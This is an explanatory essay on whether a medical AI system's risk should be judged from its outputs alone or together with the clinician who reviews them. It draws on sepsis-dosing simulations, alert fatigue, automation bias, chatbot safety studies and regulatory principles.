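# Should an AI model's risk be judged with its human reviewer included?

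## What is being judged: model outputs, reviewers and harm

Many AI systems give advice that a person should check before anyone acts on it. For example, a hospital model suggests a dose, a diagnosis or a reply to a patient's message, and a clinician accepts, changes or discards it. An evaluator can judge such a system's risk by the model's advice alone or by the advice together with the person who checks it, and the two approaches can give very different answers. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software has been advising and warning clinicians since long before the current generation of AI.

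### A dose and its three scores

A patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and needs fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A model recommends a dose, a doctor reads the recommendation, and the patient does or does not receive it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, simulated this situation with 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward at Imperial College London. Each doctor examined a mannequin, read its chart and chose hourly rates for the fluid and the drug. A screen then showed a recommended dose, and the doctors could revise their prescription. They believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had written all of them. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

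Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe, meaning extreme under- or overdoses. Testers use the term "seeded errors" for known wrong outputs like these, which they mix with normal ones to see how many a reviewer stops.

A third of the recommendations were unsafe. An assessor who scores the doctors' decisions instead gets a much lower figure, because the doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and would have let only about 13 through. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses. An assessor can't score the patient's outcome, because the patient was a mannequin.

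Even the score for decisions depends on what is counted. Counting only stopped doses gives 83%, but the study's abstract reports 92%. The higher figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable guess that the senior doctor would have rejected the dose. On that count about 6 unsafe doses get through, less than half as many as when only stopped doses are counted. Doctors' changes to their own prescriptions matter too. They made such changes in 46% of trials after seeing the recommendation, so advice can change a dose even if nobody accepts it as given.

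Judging an error by its outcome brings in a good deal of luck. NCC MERP (2022), a council on medication errors, publishes an index that sorts errors this way. A wrong dose is category B if someone intercepts it, C if it reaches the patient but causes no harm, E if it contributes to temporary harm that needs treatment, and I if it contributes to a death. The prescription could be identical in all four cases. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has a version of the index that removes some of the luck by grading an error on what it could have caused. In that version, ordering a daily anticoagulant for a patient who takes it less often counts as potential harm serious enough for a hospital stay, whether or not the patient ever bleeds.

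Decisions made by a reviewer who sees a model's advice can be much better than the advice alone. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), always following a model's advice in six hard cases would have produced the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that advice and then decided for themselves chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Even when the model recommends a correct dose and a doctor correctly approves it, the patient can die, because sepsis often kills despite good treatment.

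### The terms

The *bare output* is what the model produces, judged as if someone acted on it without checking it. A hospital can study it by running a model in *shadow mode*, recording its outputs without showing them to the people doing the work. An assessor still needs a standard to judge the outputs against. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of one model, the AI Clinician. Nobody knows the ideal dose of fluid or noradrenaline for a given sepsis patient, so the simulation study counted only extreme doses as unsafe. The score for the bare output, which looks like the most objective of the three, therefore depends on a human judgement about what counts as unsafe.

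The *reviewer*, or overseer, is the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. An AHRQ issue brief on AI in health care describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer and becoming "the final filter". The *whole system* is the model, the interface, the reviewer and the working conditions, and an assessor judges it by the decisions or outcomes these produce together. Working conditions are included because the same doctor and the same model may do worse on a crowded night shift. The doctors in the London simulation had no time pressure and no other patients waiting.

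*Inherent risk* is the risk before an assessor counts any safeguard, and *residual risk* is what remains after counting them. When the safeguard is a reviewer, the link between the two is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. If a share p of outputs would cause harm when acted on, and the catch rate is c, then the share that still gets through is

p × (1 − c).

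In the simulation, p was one third and c was 0.83, which leaves just under 6%. The researchers chose p, so neither p nor the 6% describes a real product.

The formula also treats all harmful outputs as equally bad and has no term for good advice that a reviewer rejects. The value of c depends heavily on what errors there are to catch, although the formula makes it look like a fixed property of the reviewer. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be with subtler errors.

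### Two forms of clinical decision support

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. It comes in two common forms, and the reviewer's job is different in each.

The sepsis case is an example of the advisory form, in which the software proposes something and a person checks it. The typical failure is that the person accepts wrong advice.

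In the alerting form, the person acts first and the software checks. A doctor enters a prescription, and the software compares it with the patient's record and raises an alert if something looks dangerous. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a prescribing system for an experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Users could respond to an alert by removing the medicine, or type a reason and prescribe it anyway. The typical failure with alerts is dismissing a correct warning.

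One real case contains both failures. A 16-year-old in a San Francisco hospital received about 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer, attributes this in large part to colleagues having advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the nurse who received the order for 39 pills thought this was a lot and considered asking the head nurse. The head nurse was busy, so the nurse scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The scan confirmed that the dose was 39, and the patient swallowed them all. The scanner had only repeated the order, so its confirmation was no evidence that the order was right.

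An *override* is a decision to dismiss or go against an alert or recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of alerts or recommendations that reviewers override. An override can be right, as when a doctor rejects a recommendation for an unsafe noradrenaline dose, or wrong, as when a doctor dismisses a correct overdose warning. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret until someone has worked out how many of the alerts deserved attention. PSNet reports that the vast majority of prescribing alerts are clinically unimportant and that clinicians should therefore usually ignore them.

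The habit of ignoring alerts becomes harmful when it extends to important ones. *Alert fatigue* is a decline in attention to alerts, including important ones, that comes from seeing too many of them or too many irrelevant ones. Most hospital staff would recognise it, but it has proved surprisingly hard to measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Other researchers often appear to use the override rate instead.

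Ray and colleagues give a good reason not to infer alert fatigue from a high override rate. Fatigue should dull the response to every kind of alert. If clinicians override one kind far more often than another, they may be misjudging a particular warning, or its designers may have presented it badly, and cutting the number of alerts would not fix either problem. Ray and colleagues propose measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is a better test, but it takes more work because someone has to decide which responses were appropriate.

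The two forms overlap more than their typical failures suggest. A prescriber can follow a false alert and withhold a medicine the patient needs, or take the absence of an alert as a sign that the order is safe. In both cases, the prescriber has relied on the software when other evidence was available.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

The worry about human checkers is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers who considered operators unreliable automated as much as they could and left operators the rest. Much of that remaining work was watching the automation.

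Bainbridge doubted that anyone could monitor an automatic system well. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who only watch also lose the skill they would need to take over when the plant behaves strangely, which is when control is hardest. A deeper problem is that a company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A person who cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the job to begin with, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

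Bainbridge saw problems with the obvious remedies. Managers can make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Designers can add alarms, but a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system. That last objection is still relevant to testing reviewers with seeded errors.

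Only some of this applies to a doctor reading a recommendation. The half-hour limit concerns continuous watching, whereas a doctor at a bedside makes a separate decision about each patient. The doctors in the London simulation had also written down their own dose before they saw the recommended one, so they could compare the two. The problem of authority does apply, and it gets worse as models improve.

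The term *automation bias* comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on a project for NASA's Ames Research Center, uses it for the errors people make when they rely on an automated aid that is usually right. They may follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite instruments that contradict it. They may also miss a problem that other available evidence points to, because the aid did not mention it. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, examines the same errors in pilots of computerised cockpits and describes the pattern as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

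People also miss problems when they work without software, so a missed problem does not prove automation bias. Skitka gave the same monitoring task to people with and without an automated aid. When the aid did not flag an event, both groups had the same information, but the group with the aid missed more of these events. Any claim that software has made a reviewer worse needs a similar comparison with an unaided person on the same case.

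*Automation complacency*, which is closely related to automation bias, is the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes how the idea later spread to medicine.

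The terms "commission error" and "omission error" can mislead because they are used for both people and AI models. The aviation researchers applied them to a person who followed a wrong instruction (commission) or missed an unflagged problem (omission). In assessments of AI models, they usually apply to a model that recommends something harmful (commission) or leaves out something needed (omission). For reviewers, it is clearer to say that they followed a wrong output or missed a problem the system did not flag.

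### Three positions

There are three main views on how to account for the reviewer when judging an AI model's risk. The first is to judge the model's output alone, as if it reached the patient unreviewed. The second is to judge the model and reviewer together, because a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The third is to report both results, but credit reviewers only with the share of harmful outputs they have been measured to catch.

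## The case for judging the model's output by itself

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, comes closest to a scholarly defence of the first position. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants regulators to test medical AI as an independent tool, with minimal oversight by clinicians, and wants experts to audit random samples of its work once it is in use. But even Price doesn't fully hold the position. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price also asked for monitoring of how "the combination of human and AI" performs over time. Most other writers who supply arguments for the position also distrust reviewers but don't propose leaving them out of the assessment.

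### One model, many settings

A developer can offer the same model to a teaching hospital, a rural clinic with one nurse and a company that runs a public chatbot. The hospital and the clinic have different reviewers, and the chatbot has none. A risk score that includes a reviewer therefore applies to only one of these settings, whereas a score for the output alone seems to apply to all three.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) studied medical advice that reaches patients without review. They asked four public chatbots 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written which. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. One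 GPT-4o answer suggested a little water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, though water can kill a young infant. No clinician checks such an answer before a parent reads it, so the error is caught only if the parent recognizes it. The answers date from late 2024, so the percentages describe old models, but any public chatbot's answers still reach users without a clinician's review.

Price (2024) writes in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that an expert in the loop "need not be assumed", and thinks AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check it loses most of its value for a clinic that doesn't have one. Testing the tool with an ophthalmologist present would measure its safety in the setting that needs it least.

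This argument is good, but it proves slightly less than it seems to. The same model may produce different outputs in different settings, because patients ask short questions and leave out important facts, while a doctor can supply a history and test results. The most common fault that Draelos and colleagues found was a failure to ask for missing history, which would matter much less if a doctor had already typed it in. Even without choosing a reviewer, an assessor therefore has to choose whose questions to test the model on.

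### Reviewers nobody has measured

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs would cause harm if someone acted on them. If reviewers catch 95% of those, 0.5% of all outputs get through and do harm. If reviewers catch only 40%, 6% of all outputs do. A developer who assumes a 95% catch rate when the true rate is 40% understates the risk twelvefold, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) explain why such assumptions tend to be too optimistic. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This protects patients only if clinicians who are already short of time can also find and correct the errors of systems whose workings they can't see, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues call "a fragile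 assumption".

According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A line in a risk file saying that a clinician reviews every output doesn't establish any of these. A Lancet viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), describes much of this oversight as symbolic. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, cites time pressure and cognitive load as reasons to study the model's own errors.

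In the BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the clinician in the loop is shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. The article doesn't conclude that the model's output should be assessed by itself. Someone who accepts both claims could still want to test reviewers, if only to find out how bad the problem is.

Their own opening example depends on a reviewer. An endocrinologist looks at a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means extra documentation, a patient to reassure and, if the tool was right, a delayed cancer diagnosis. An assessor who scored only the output would count a correct flag as a success and miss the delay caused by overriding it.

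### Passing on the burden

Counting the reviewer can also reward a developer for a worse product. One model might give harmful advice in 2% of cases and another in 10%. If doctors catch 80% of the second model's harmful outputs and nobody checks the first, both end up at 2%. An assessor who looks only at final decisions would rate them equal. But the doctors using the second model have to find and fix 80 harmful outputs in every thousand cases, and the developer benefits from that work without paying for it.

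*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, says the clinician has become "a crutch for manufacturers to defer risk out of their products". Lawton and colleagues similarly complain in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that the usual arrangement reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving the clinician accountable for the result. But they too want assessors to consider the whole clinical context, so their complaint only partly supports scoring outputs alone.

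Some of what reviewers are asked to do is also nearly impossible. The Regulatory Review recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where it was developed but failed at other hospitals. It had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor who sees one X-ray at a time has little chance of spotting that problem. Testing the model's outputs on X-rays from several hospitals would probably reveal it quickly.

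This argument is about incentives, and it would be stronger with a documented case of a developer that shipped a weaker model because reviewers would catch its errors. The argument also doesn't require ignoring the reviewer, since a regulator could set a maximum rate of harmful outputs for the model and still count the reviewer afterwards.

### Cheap and repeatable scores

Testing a model's output by itself is faster than studying how people review it. Evaluators can put a stored set of questions to a new model as soon as it comes out, while the London sepsis simulation needed a mock ward and dozens of intensive-care doctors.

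*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports that 25.8% of GPT-3.5's answers to 376 medical prompts were judged inappropriate, compared with 16% of GPT-4's. The same prompts were later tried on the newer GPT-4o, which did worse than GPT-4, with 20.4% of its answers judged inappropriate. Upgrades also introduced errors, as 21.5% of the answers that were appropriate from GPT-3.5 were inappropriate from updated models. A hospital would want to know that before accepting an upgrade, and a trial with doctors might not finish while the model is still on the market.

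Asking a chatbot the questions takes little work, but having physicians grade the answers takes a lot. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that developers had updated the chatbots before the physicians finished grading, and that nobody can quickly repeat a manual test at every update.

Automated judges solve the speed problem. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five language models scored 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, producing 99,715 scores. The models scored harm very differently, however. One model's scores for social harm averaged about twice the panel's, and another's scores for informational harm, such as factual errors, averaged 40% of the panel's. Taking the median of the five limits the influence of any one model, but the study had no physicians' ratings to check the median against. The panel flagged 13.4% of answers to one set of exam questions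 as critical, but doctors might have called a different share dangerous.

### The person inside the score

Scoring a model's output by itself can't entirely exclude people from the assessment. Advice has no effect until somebody uses it, so anyone who rates its harm has to assume how that person will use it.

In 2022, Google researchers asked clinicians to rate the severity and likelihood of possible harm from answers by Med-PaLM, an early medical language model. The clinicians were to assume that a consumer or a physician might act on the answer. A parent might well give a baby water on a chatbot's suggestion, but a paediatrician almost certainly would not. A single rating for "likelihood of harm" doesn't show which reader the clinician had in mind.

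Draelos and colleagues more specifically define an answer as unsafe if it could harm a patient when the patient or a caregiver acts on it. That definition suits a public chatbot, but a hospital buying the same model for its doctors can't simply reuse the resulting figure. Even their category for poor writing depends on the reader, since one of its examples is a long answer with the critical information at the end, where a patient is unlikely to see it.

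The assumption is harder to defend when a model leaves something out. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, presented real hospital admissions and written cases to AI systems in stages, showing them only the evidence available at each point. They rated each decision by its foreseeable consequences if someone adopted the recommendation or omitted a required action. In the cohort from a Chinese teaching hospital, the most common failure was omitting a time-critical action. A missing recommendation harms the patient only if the doctor doesn't think of the treatment either. Scoring it as harmful assumes that the doctor does only what the model recommends, which is much less plausible than assuming that a doctor sometimes accepts a bad dose.

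Judging a model's output as if someone had acted on it is a defensible convention. It is simple and usually cautious, and assessors can apply it to every model in the same way.

### Who decides what is harmful

Two raters who share that convention can still disagree about harm. Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge every decision in their audit. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then scored each decision in a sample, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The automated judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference standard.

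The two also disagreed about which decisions were unsafe. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was higher, at 0.54, on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

Replacing the machine with a doctor wouldn't settle what counts as safe. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds all rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe was only 0.16. Agreement may have been low partly because all 50 cases were errors, so there were no obviously safe decisions to agree on. But *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, also found less agreement on safety than on other qualities of an answer, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues seem right to conclude that a safety rate is "a claim about a stated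 standard".

Unreliable grading distorts absolute rates more than comparisons between models. In the chatbot test, only one physician rated each question, so a strict physician could have pushed the percentages up. But the same physician rated all four chatbots' answers to that question and would have been equally strict with each, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 5% or 13% rates. An automated judge that doubled every model's rate would also do little harm to a ranking. But with a kappa of 0.21, the judge can't be assumed to make mistakes evenly across models unless someone checks.

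### Is the bare output a worst case?

An imperfect score for the model's output alone would still be very useful if it gave an upper limit on harm. The argument is that it does, because a reviewer can only remove harmful outputs and so can't make the model more dangerous.

The formula p × (1 − c) has this assumption built in, because it can never exceed p. To count the harm that a reviewer adds, let w be the share of harmless outputs after which the reviewer makes a harmful decision. The total share of cases that end in a harmful decision is then

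p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × w.

A model's unreviewed output is the worst case only if reviewers prevent at least as much harm as they add. This condition holds when (1 − p) × w is no larger than p × c, where p is the share of outputs that are harmful, c is the share of those that reviewers catch, and w is the share of harmless outputs that reviewers make harmful. If 10% of outputs are harmful and reviewers catch 80% of them, reviewers can make up to about 9% of the harmless outputs harmful before they make things worse overall. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, the limit falls to about 0.8%. Treating the unreviewed output as the worst case is therefore least safe for models that produce the fewest harmful outputs.

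Reviewers do reject good advice. Doctors in the London simulation rejected 29% of the safe doses, which makes it hard to believe that w is zero. The 29% isn't an estimate of w, though, since most of those doctors would presumably have given a reasonable dose of their own.

There is also evidence that people can do worse than the model they are using. Price describes work by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians did worse than the model alone when they received a little accurate information about its recommendations, and better when they received plenty. When the information was plentiful but only somewhat accurate, they did worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes the broader point that AI alone can beat people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though many participants in those studies had never used advanced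 generative AI.

A reviewer's correct advice can also add risk. Chen and colleagues stopped AI systems at their first error, told them what was wrong and what to do instead, and let them continue. This fixed 73.6% of the errors. But a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the corrections within two decision points, compared with 19.7% when they only told the system to reconsider. Some systems seem to have kept following a correction after new evidence had made it outdated. The corrections were scripted, so the figures don't describe doctors at work, but they suggest that a model's later outputs depend on what the reviewer told it earlier. A score from an uninterrupted run therefore can't set an upper limit on the risk from those later outputs.

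Defenders of output scoring can reasonably reply with a narrower claim, that the bare output shows the worst-case harm from *following* the model. The endocrinologist who overrides a correct cancer warning had already judged the nodule benign and would have missed the cancer without the tool, so it is unfair to blame the model for that harm. This argument holds as long as the reviewer decides no worse than an unaided doctor would. It fails if a misleading explanation or a badly designed screen leads a doctor to abandon a correct decision.

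Supporters of judging the output by itself can also argue that reviewers shouldn't get credit if they add harm. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a JAMA article in which Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may worsen clinical performance. Two of the three, a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, have an obvious commercial interest. Medical Economics reports a more conditional version of the argument, that adding a physician tends to worsen outcomes once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at the task. If a hospital removed the reviewer for that reason, it would be right to judge the model's output by itself. But while a doctor still makes the final decision, the patient is exposed to the doctor's mistakes as well as the model's.

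## The case for judging the whole system

The argument for judging a model together with its reviewer starts from the fact that a dangerous sentence hurts nobody until someone acts on it. Whether anyone does depends on who reads it, at what point in their work, and through what interface. Supporters conclude that an estimate of harm must account for these things.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example in which the interface could matter a great deal. A model examines a bone marrow cell and gives a 52% probability that it is a plasma cell and a 48% probability that it is a different kind of cell. The answer matters because too many plasma cells can mean multiple myeloma, a cancer that doctors treat with demanding chemotherapy. The model's calculation is the same whatever the screen shows, but a pathologist who sees only "plasma cell" gets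 what looks like a confident answer, while one who sees both percentages can tell that the result is nearly even and will probably look again.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. A score for the output alone does estimate harm, but only for a reader who always follows the model. A better argument is that no hospital employs such a reader, so the estimate doesn't describe the harm to any hospital's patients.

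### Safety as a property of systems

Engineers made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes reliability from safety. An engineer can test how reliably a valve meets its specification, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing the plant it will go into.

One of Leveson's examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. But the software engineers had taken such signals to mean that it had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, as did the barcode scanner in the San Francisco overdose.

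Leveson applies the same reasoning to people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, killing 193 people, after it sailed with its bow doors open. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. A light would probably have helped more than a more careful captain. On this view, it makes little sense to judge a reviewer without considering what the reviewer can see.

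The comparison with a valve has limits, because an assessor can learn something about safety from a model's output alone. For example, a recommendation for ten times the right dose is dangerous in almost any hospital. This information is closer to what Leveson calls reliability, but a hospital would still want to know it.

The best-known version of this argument for AI is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is a phishing email, which can be an ordinary email with a malicious link. The model that writes the email is not given the page behind the link, so a developer could not stop it from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without first specifying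 a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, which limits how far it applies to debates about clinical AI. They exclude overreliance on flawed medical advice from their argument and write that for such harms "studying models makes sense". A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of that, since they see some use in testing models, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest.

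If safety depends on context, a developer who sells to 200 hospitals has 200 contexts to consider. Supporters can reply that the risk really does differ between hospitals and that a single score would hide this. The developer could test the system in a few typical settings and tell buyers which ones. This is reasonable but hard to do well, because two kinds of reviewer, two interfaces and two shifts already make eight combinations. A small rural clinic is also an unlikely test site, and by the supporters' own reasoning, it can't assume that a teaching hospital's result applies to it.

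### A dose that any clinician would reject

Suppose a model recommends a hundred times the normal dose of a common drug. An assessor who scores only the model's outputs would record a potentially fatal error. But a doctor would probably notice at once and enter the right dose, and the patient would be unharmed.

Errors like this can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model makes 100 absurd errors in every 10,000 recommendations, and doctors reject 99 of them. Another makes only 20 errors, but they are plausible, such as a normal dose for a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug, and doctors reject half. The first model leads to 1 harmful dose and the second leads to 10. Output scoring makes the second model look five times safer, although the first is ten times safer for patients.

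We can't assume that any clinician would reject an absurd dose. The 38-fold overdose in San Francisco reached the patient, and doctors in the London sepsis simulation would have let some extreme doses through. Festor and colleagues also tracked the eyes of half the doctors. These doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones (37% more fixations), but didn't return to the patient's chart or monitor any more often. They seem to have noticed something odd without checking the evidence to find out why. An assessor therefore can't tell from an output alone whether reviewers will catch it, so somebody has to test the reviewers.

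A developer who runs that test can choose a team that makes the results look better. Senior specialists in a quiet room will probably reject more bad doses than a tired junior doctor at night. Even researchers with no product to sell can end up with an unrepresentative group. Festor and colleagues recruited partly by convenience, and 21% of their doctors had some experience of AI research.

One reply is that developers can also choose questions that make their model look good in an output test, so both methods need independent testers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend outside testers for misuse, because a developer has little reason to look hard for problems it can't fix. But independent testers still need volunteers, and the doctors with the least time to check a model's advice are also likely to have the least time for a study.

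### A correct alert among hundreds

An assessor who scores outputs counts every correct alert as a success, but if the alert is one of hundreds, the doctor may never read it. An unread alert doesn't help the patient, though by itself it doesn't leave them worse off than having no alert, unless the doctor was relying on the system for a warning.

A correct alert can do harm by taking attention from a more important one. Suppose a doctor has time to read 20 alerts properly in a shift, 200 arrive, and the doctor can't tell at a glance which ones matter. The doctor will read about 10% of the important alerts. If the hospital then adds 100 alerts per shift that are always accurate but rarely important, the doctor will read less than 7% of the important ones, even though the share of alerts that are correct may well have gone up. A doctor who can sort alerts quickly would do better, but scoring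 alerts individually would not reveal the problem.

Alerts that look accurate can fail to improve patients' outcomes, although the evidence doesn't show that crowding is the cause. A trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, found no overall difference in outcomes among more than 6,000 patients, but at two non-teaching hospitals 15.6% of patients died with the alert and 8.6% without it (Physician's Weekly). The trial's leader, F. Perry Wilson, considered whether clinicians gave too much fluid or got distracted, but found no "one clear culprit" (Medical Xpress, *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though the alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney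 injury.

### Before or after the doctor decides

Suppose a model suggests that a breathless patient has pneumonia. A doctor who sees the suggestion before making a diagnosis may look for signs of pneumonia and stop there. A doctor who has already diagnosed a blood clot in the lung may look again or dismiss the suggestion. The model's output gets the same score in both cases, but the patient could get different treatment.

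Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, list timing among eight ways that arrangements between clinicians and software differ. They distinguish "human-first" protocols, in which the clinician forms a view before seeing the software's advice, from "AI-first" ones. Neither is obviously safer. Human-first should protect the clinician's independent judgement, but it takes longer and may make the clinician reluctant to accept a good correction.

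Advice can also arrive too late to matter. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, note that a recommendation may be unnecessary if it appears after the clinician has entered an order. An alert about a dangerous order can still be useful then, because the order can still be stopped.

A study that includes the reviewer can still test the wrong system if the reviewer sees the AI's output at a different point than in practice. The London doctors saw the recommendation only after choosing a dose, so their catch rate may not hold on a ward where the recommendation is already on the screen when the doctor arrives. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, studies typically have a clinician review the case before seeing the AI's prediction, while hospitals may use the same kind of tool for bedside alerts or triage.

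### Agreement is a poor measure

An assessor who accepts all this must still decide what to measure. The usual choice is whether clinicians agreed with the AI when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues think this misses much of what decision support does. They criticise four common measures, which they call a "trap" after the measures' initials: trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

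One problem is that clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it and do something else, rather than simply accept or reject it. Another is that the AI's task is often only a small part of the clinician's. A study might record that a wrong diagnosis "misled" a doctor, when in practice the same suggestion could have led the doctor to order a test that improved the outcome. Clinicians also use AI in ways its designers didn't plan, such as using its explanation to justify a decision to colleagues or discuss it with a patient.

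The London simulation shows what a yes-or-no measure can miss. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far the advice had pulled each doctor's own prescription:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose).

A score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. A doctor who starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.15 scores 0.25. Doctors stopped unsafe doses far more often than safe ones, but their influence scores didn't differ significantly between the two. With only 38 doctors, the study could easily have missed a difference. Still, a doctor can reject a bad recommendation and yet choose a dose closer to it, and an assessor who counts only rejections would record that as a complete success.

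*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper, with arguments and examples but no new experiment. It is more persuasive about benefits than about risk. Better conversations with patients are valuable, but they don't offset a fatal dose. The point about tests does bear on harm, but a wrong suggestion can also lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance but want more realistic studies, such as ones where radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting one.

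Whole-system results are harder to reuse when the AI's role changes. Sivaraman and colleagues warn against expecting a finding about an AI in one role, such as an assistant, to hold in another, such as an alert system. A hospital that changes how it uses a model may need a new study even if the model, staff and patients stay the same.

### The human-AI team

Medical regulators have adopted much of the whole-system view in principle. The US, Canadian and British regulators set out ten joint principles in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Where a model has a human in the loop, the seventh asks developers to focus on the performance of "the Human-AI team", "rather than just the performance of ...". As the word "just" indicates, the regulators still expect developers to test the model.

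The International Medical Device Regulators Forum strengthened the principle in its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Developers should now assess the team in the environment where people will use the device, and consider users' skills, user error and the potential for overreliance. The new version also covers foreseeable misuse, so a developer can't assume that every reviewer will follow the instructions. But its principle on monitoring is weaker, because it omits the 2021 version's reference to a model's safety "as it is used by the human-AI team".

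DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, provides a more detailed checklist. Gitau cites its requirement to document how a system communicates uncertainty to its users. It also requires researchers to describe how they recruited and trained those users, when in the workflow users saw the advice, and why users departed from it. The experts who drafted it decided that users are study participants, just as patients are. They left out users' trust in the AI because no accepted way to measure it existed. But the guideline governs only reporting, so researchers who never studied how users' performance changed with experience can comply by saying so and explaining why.

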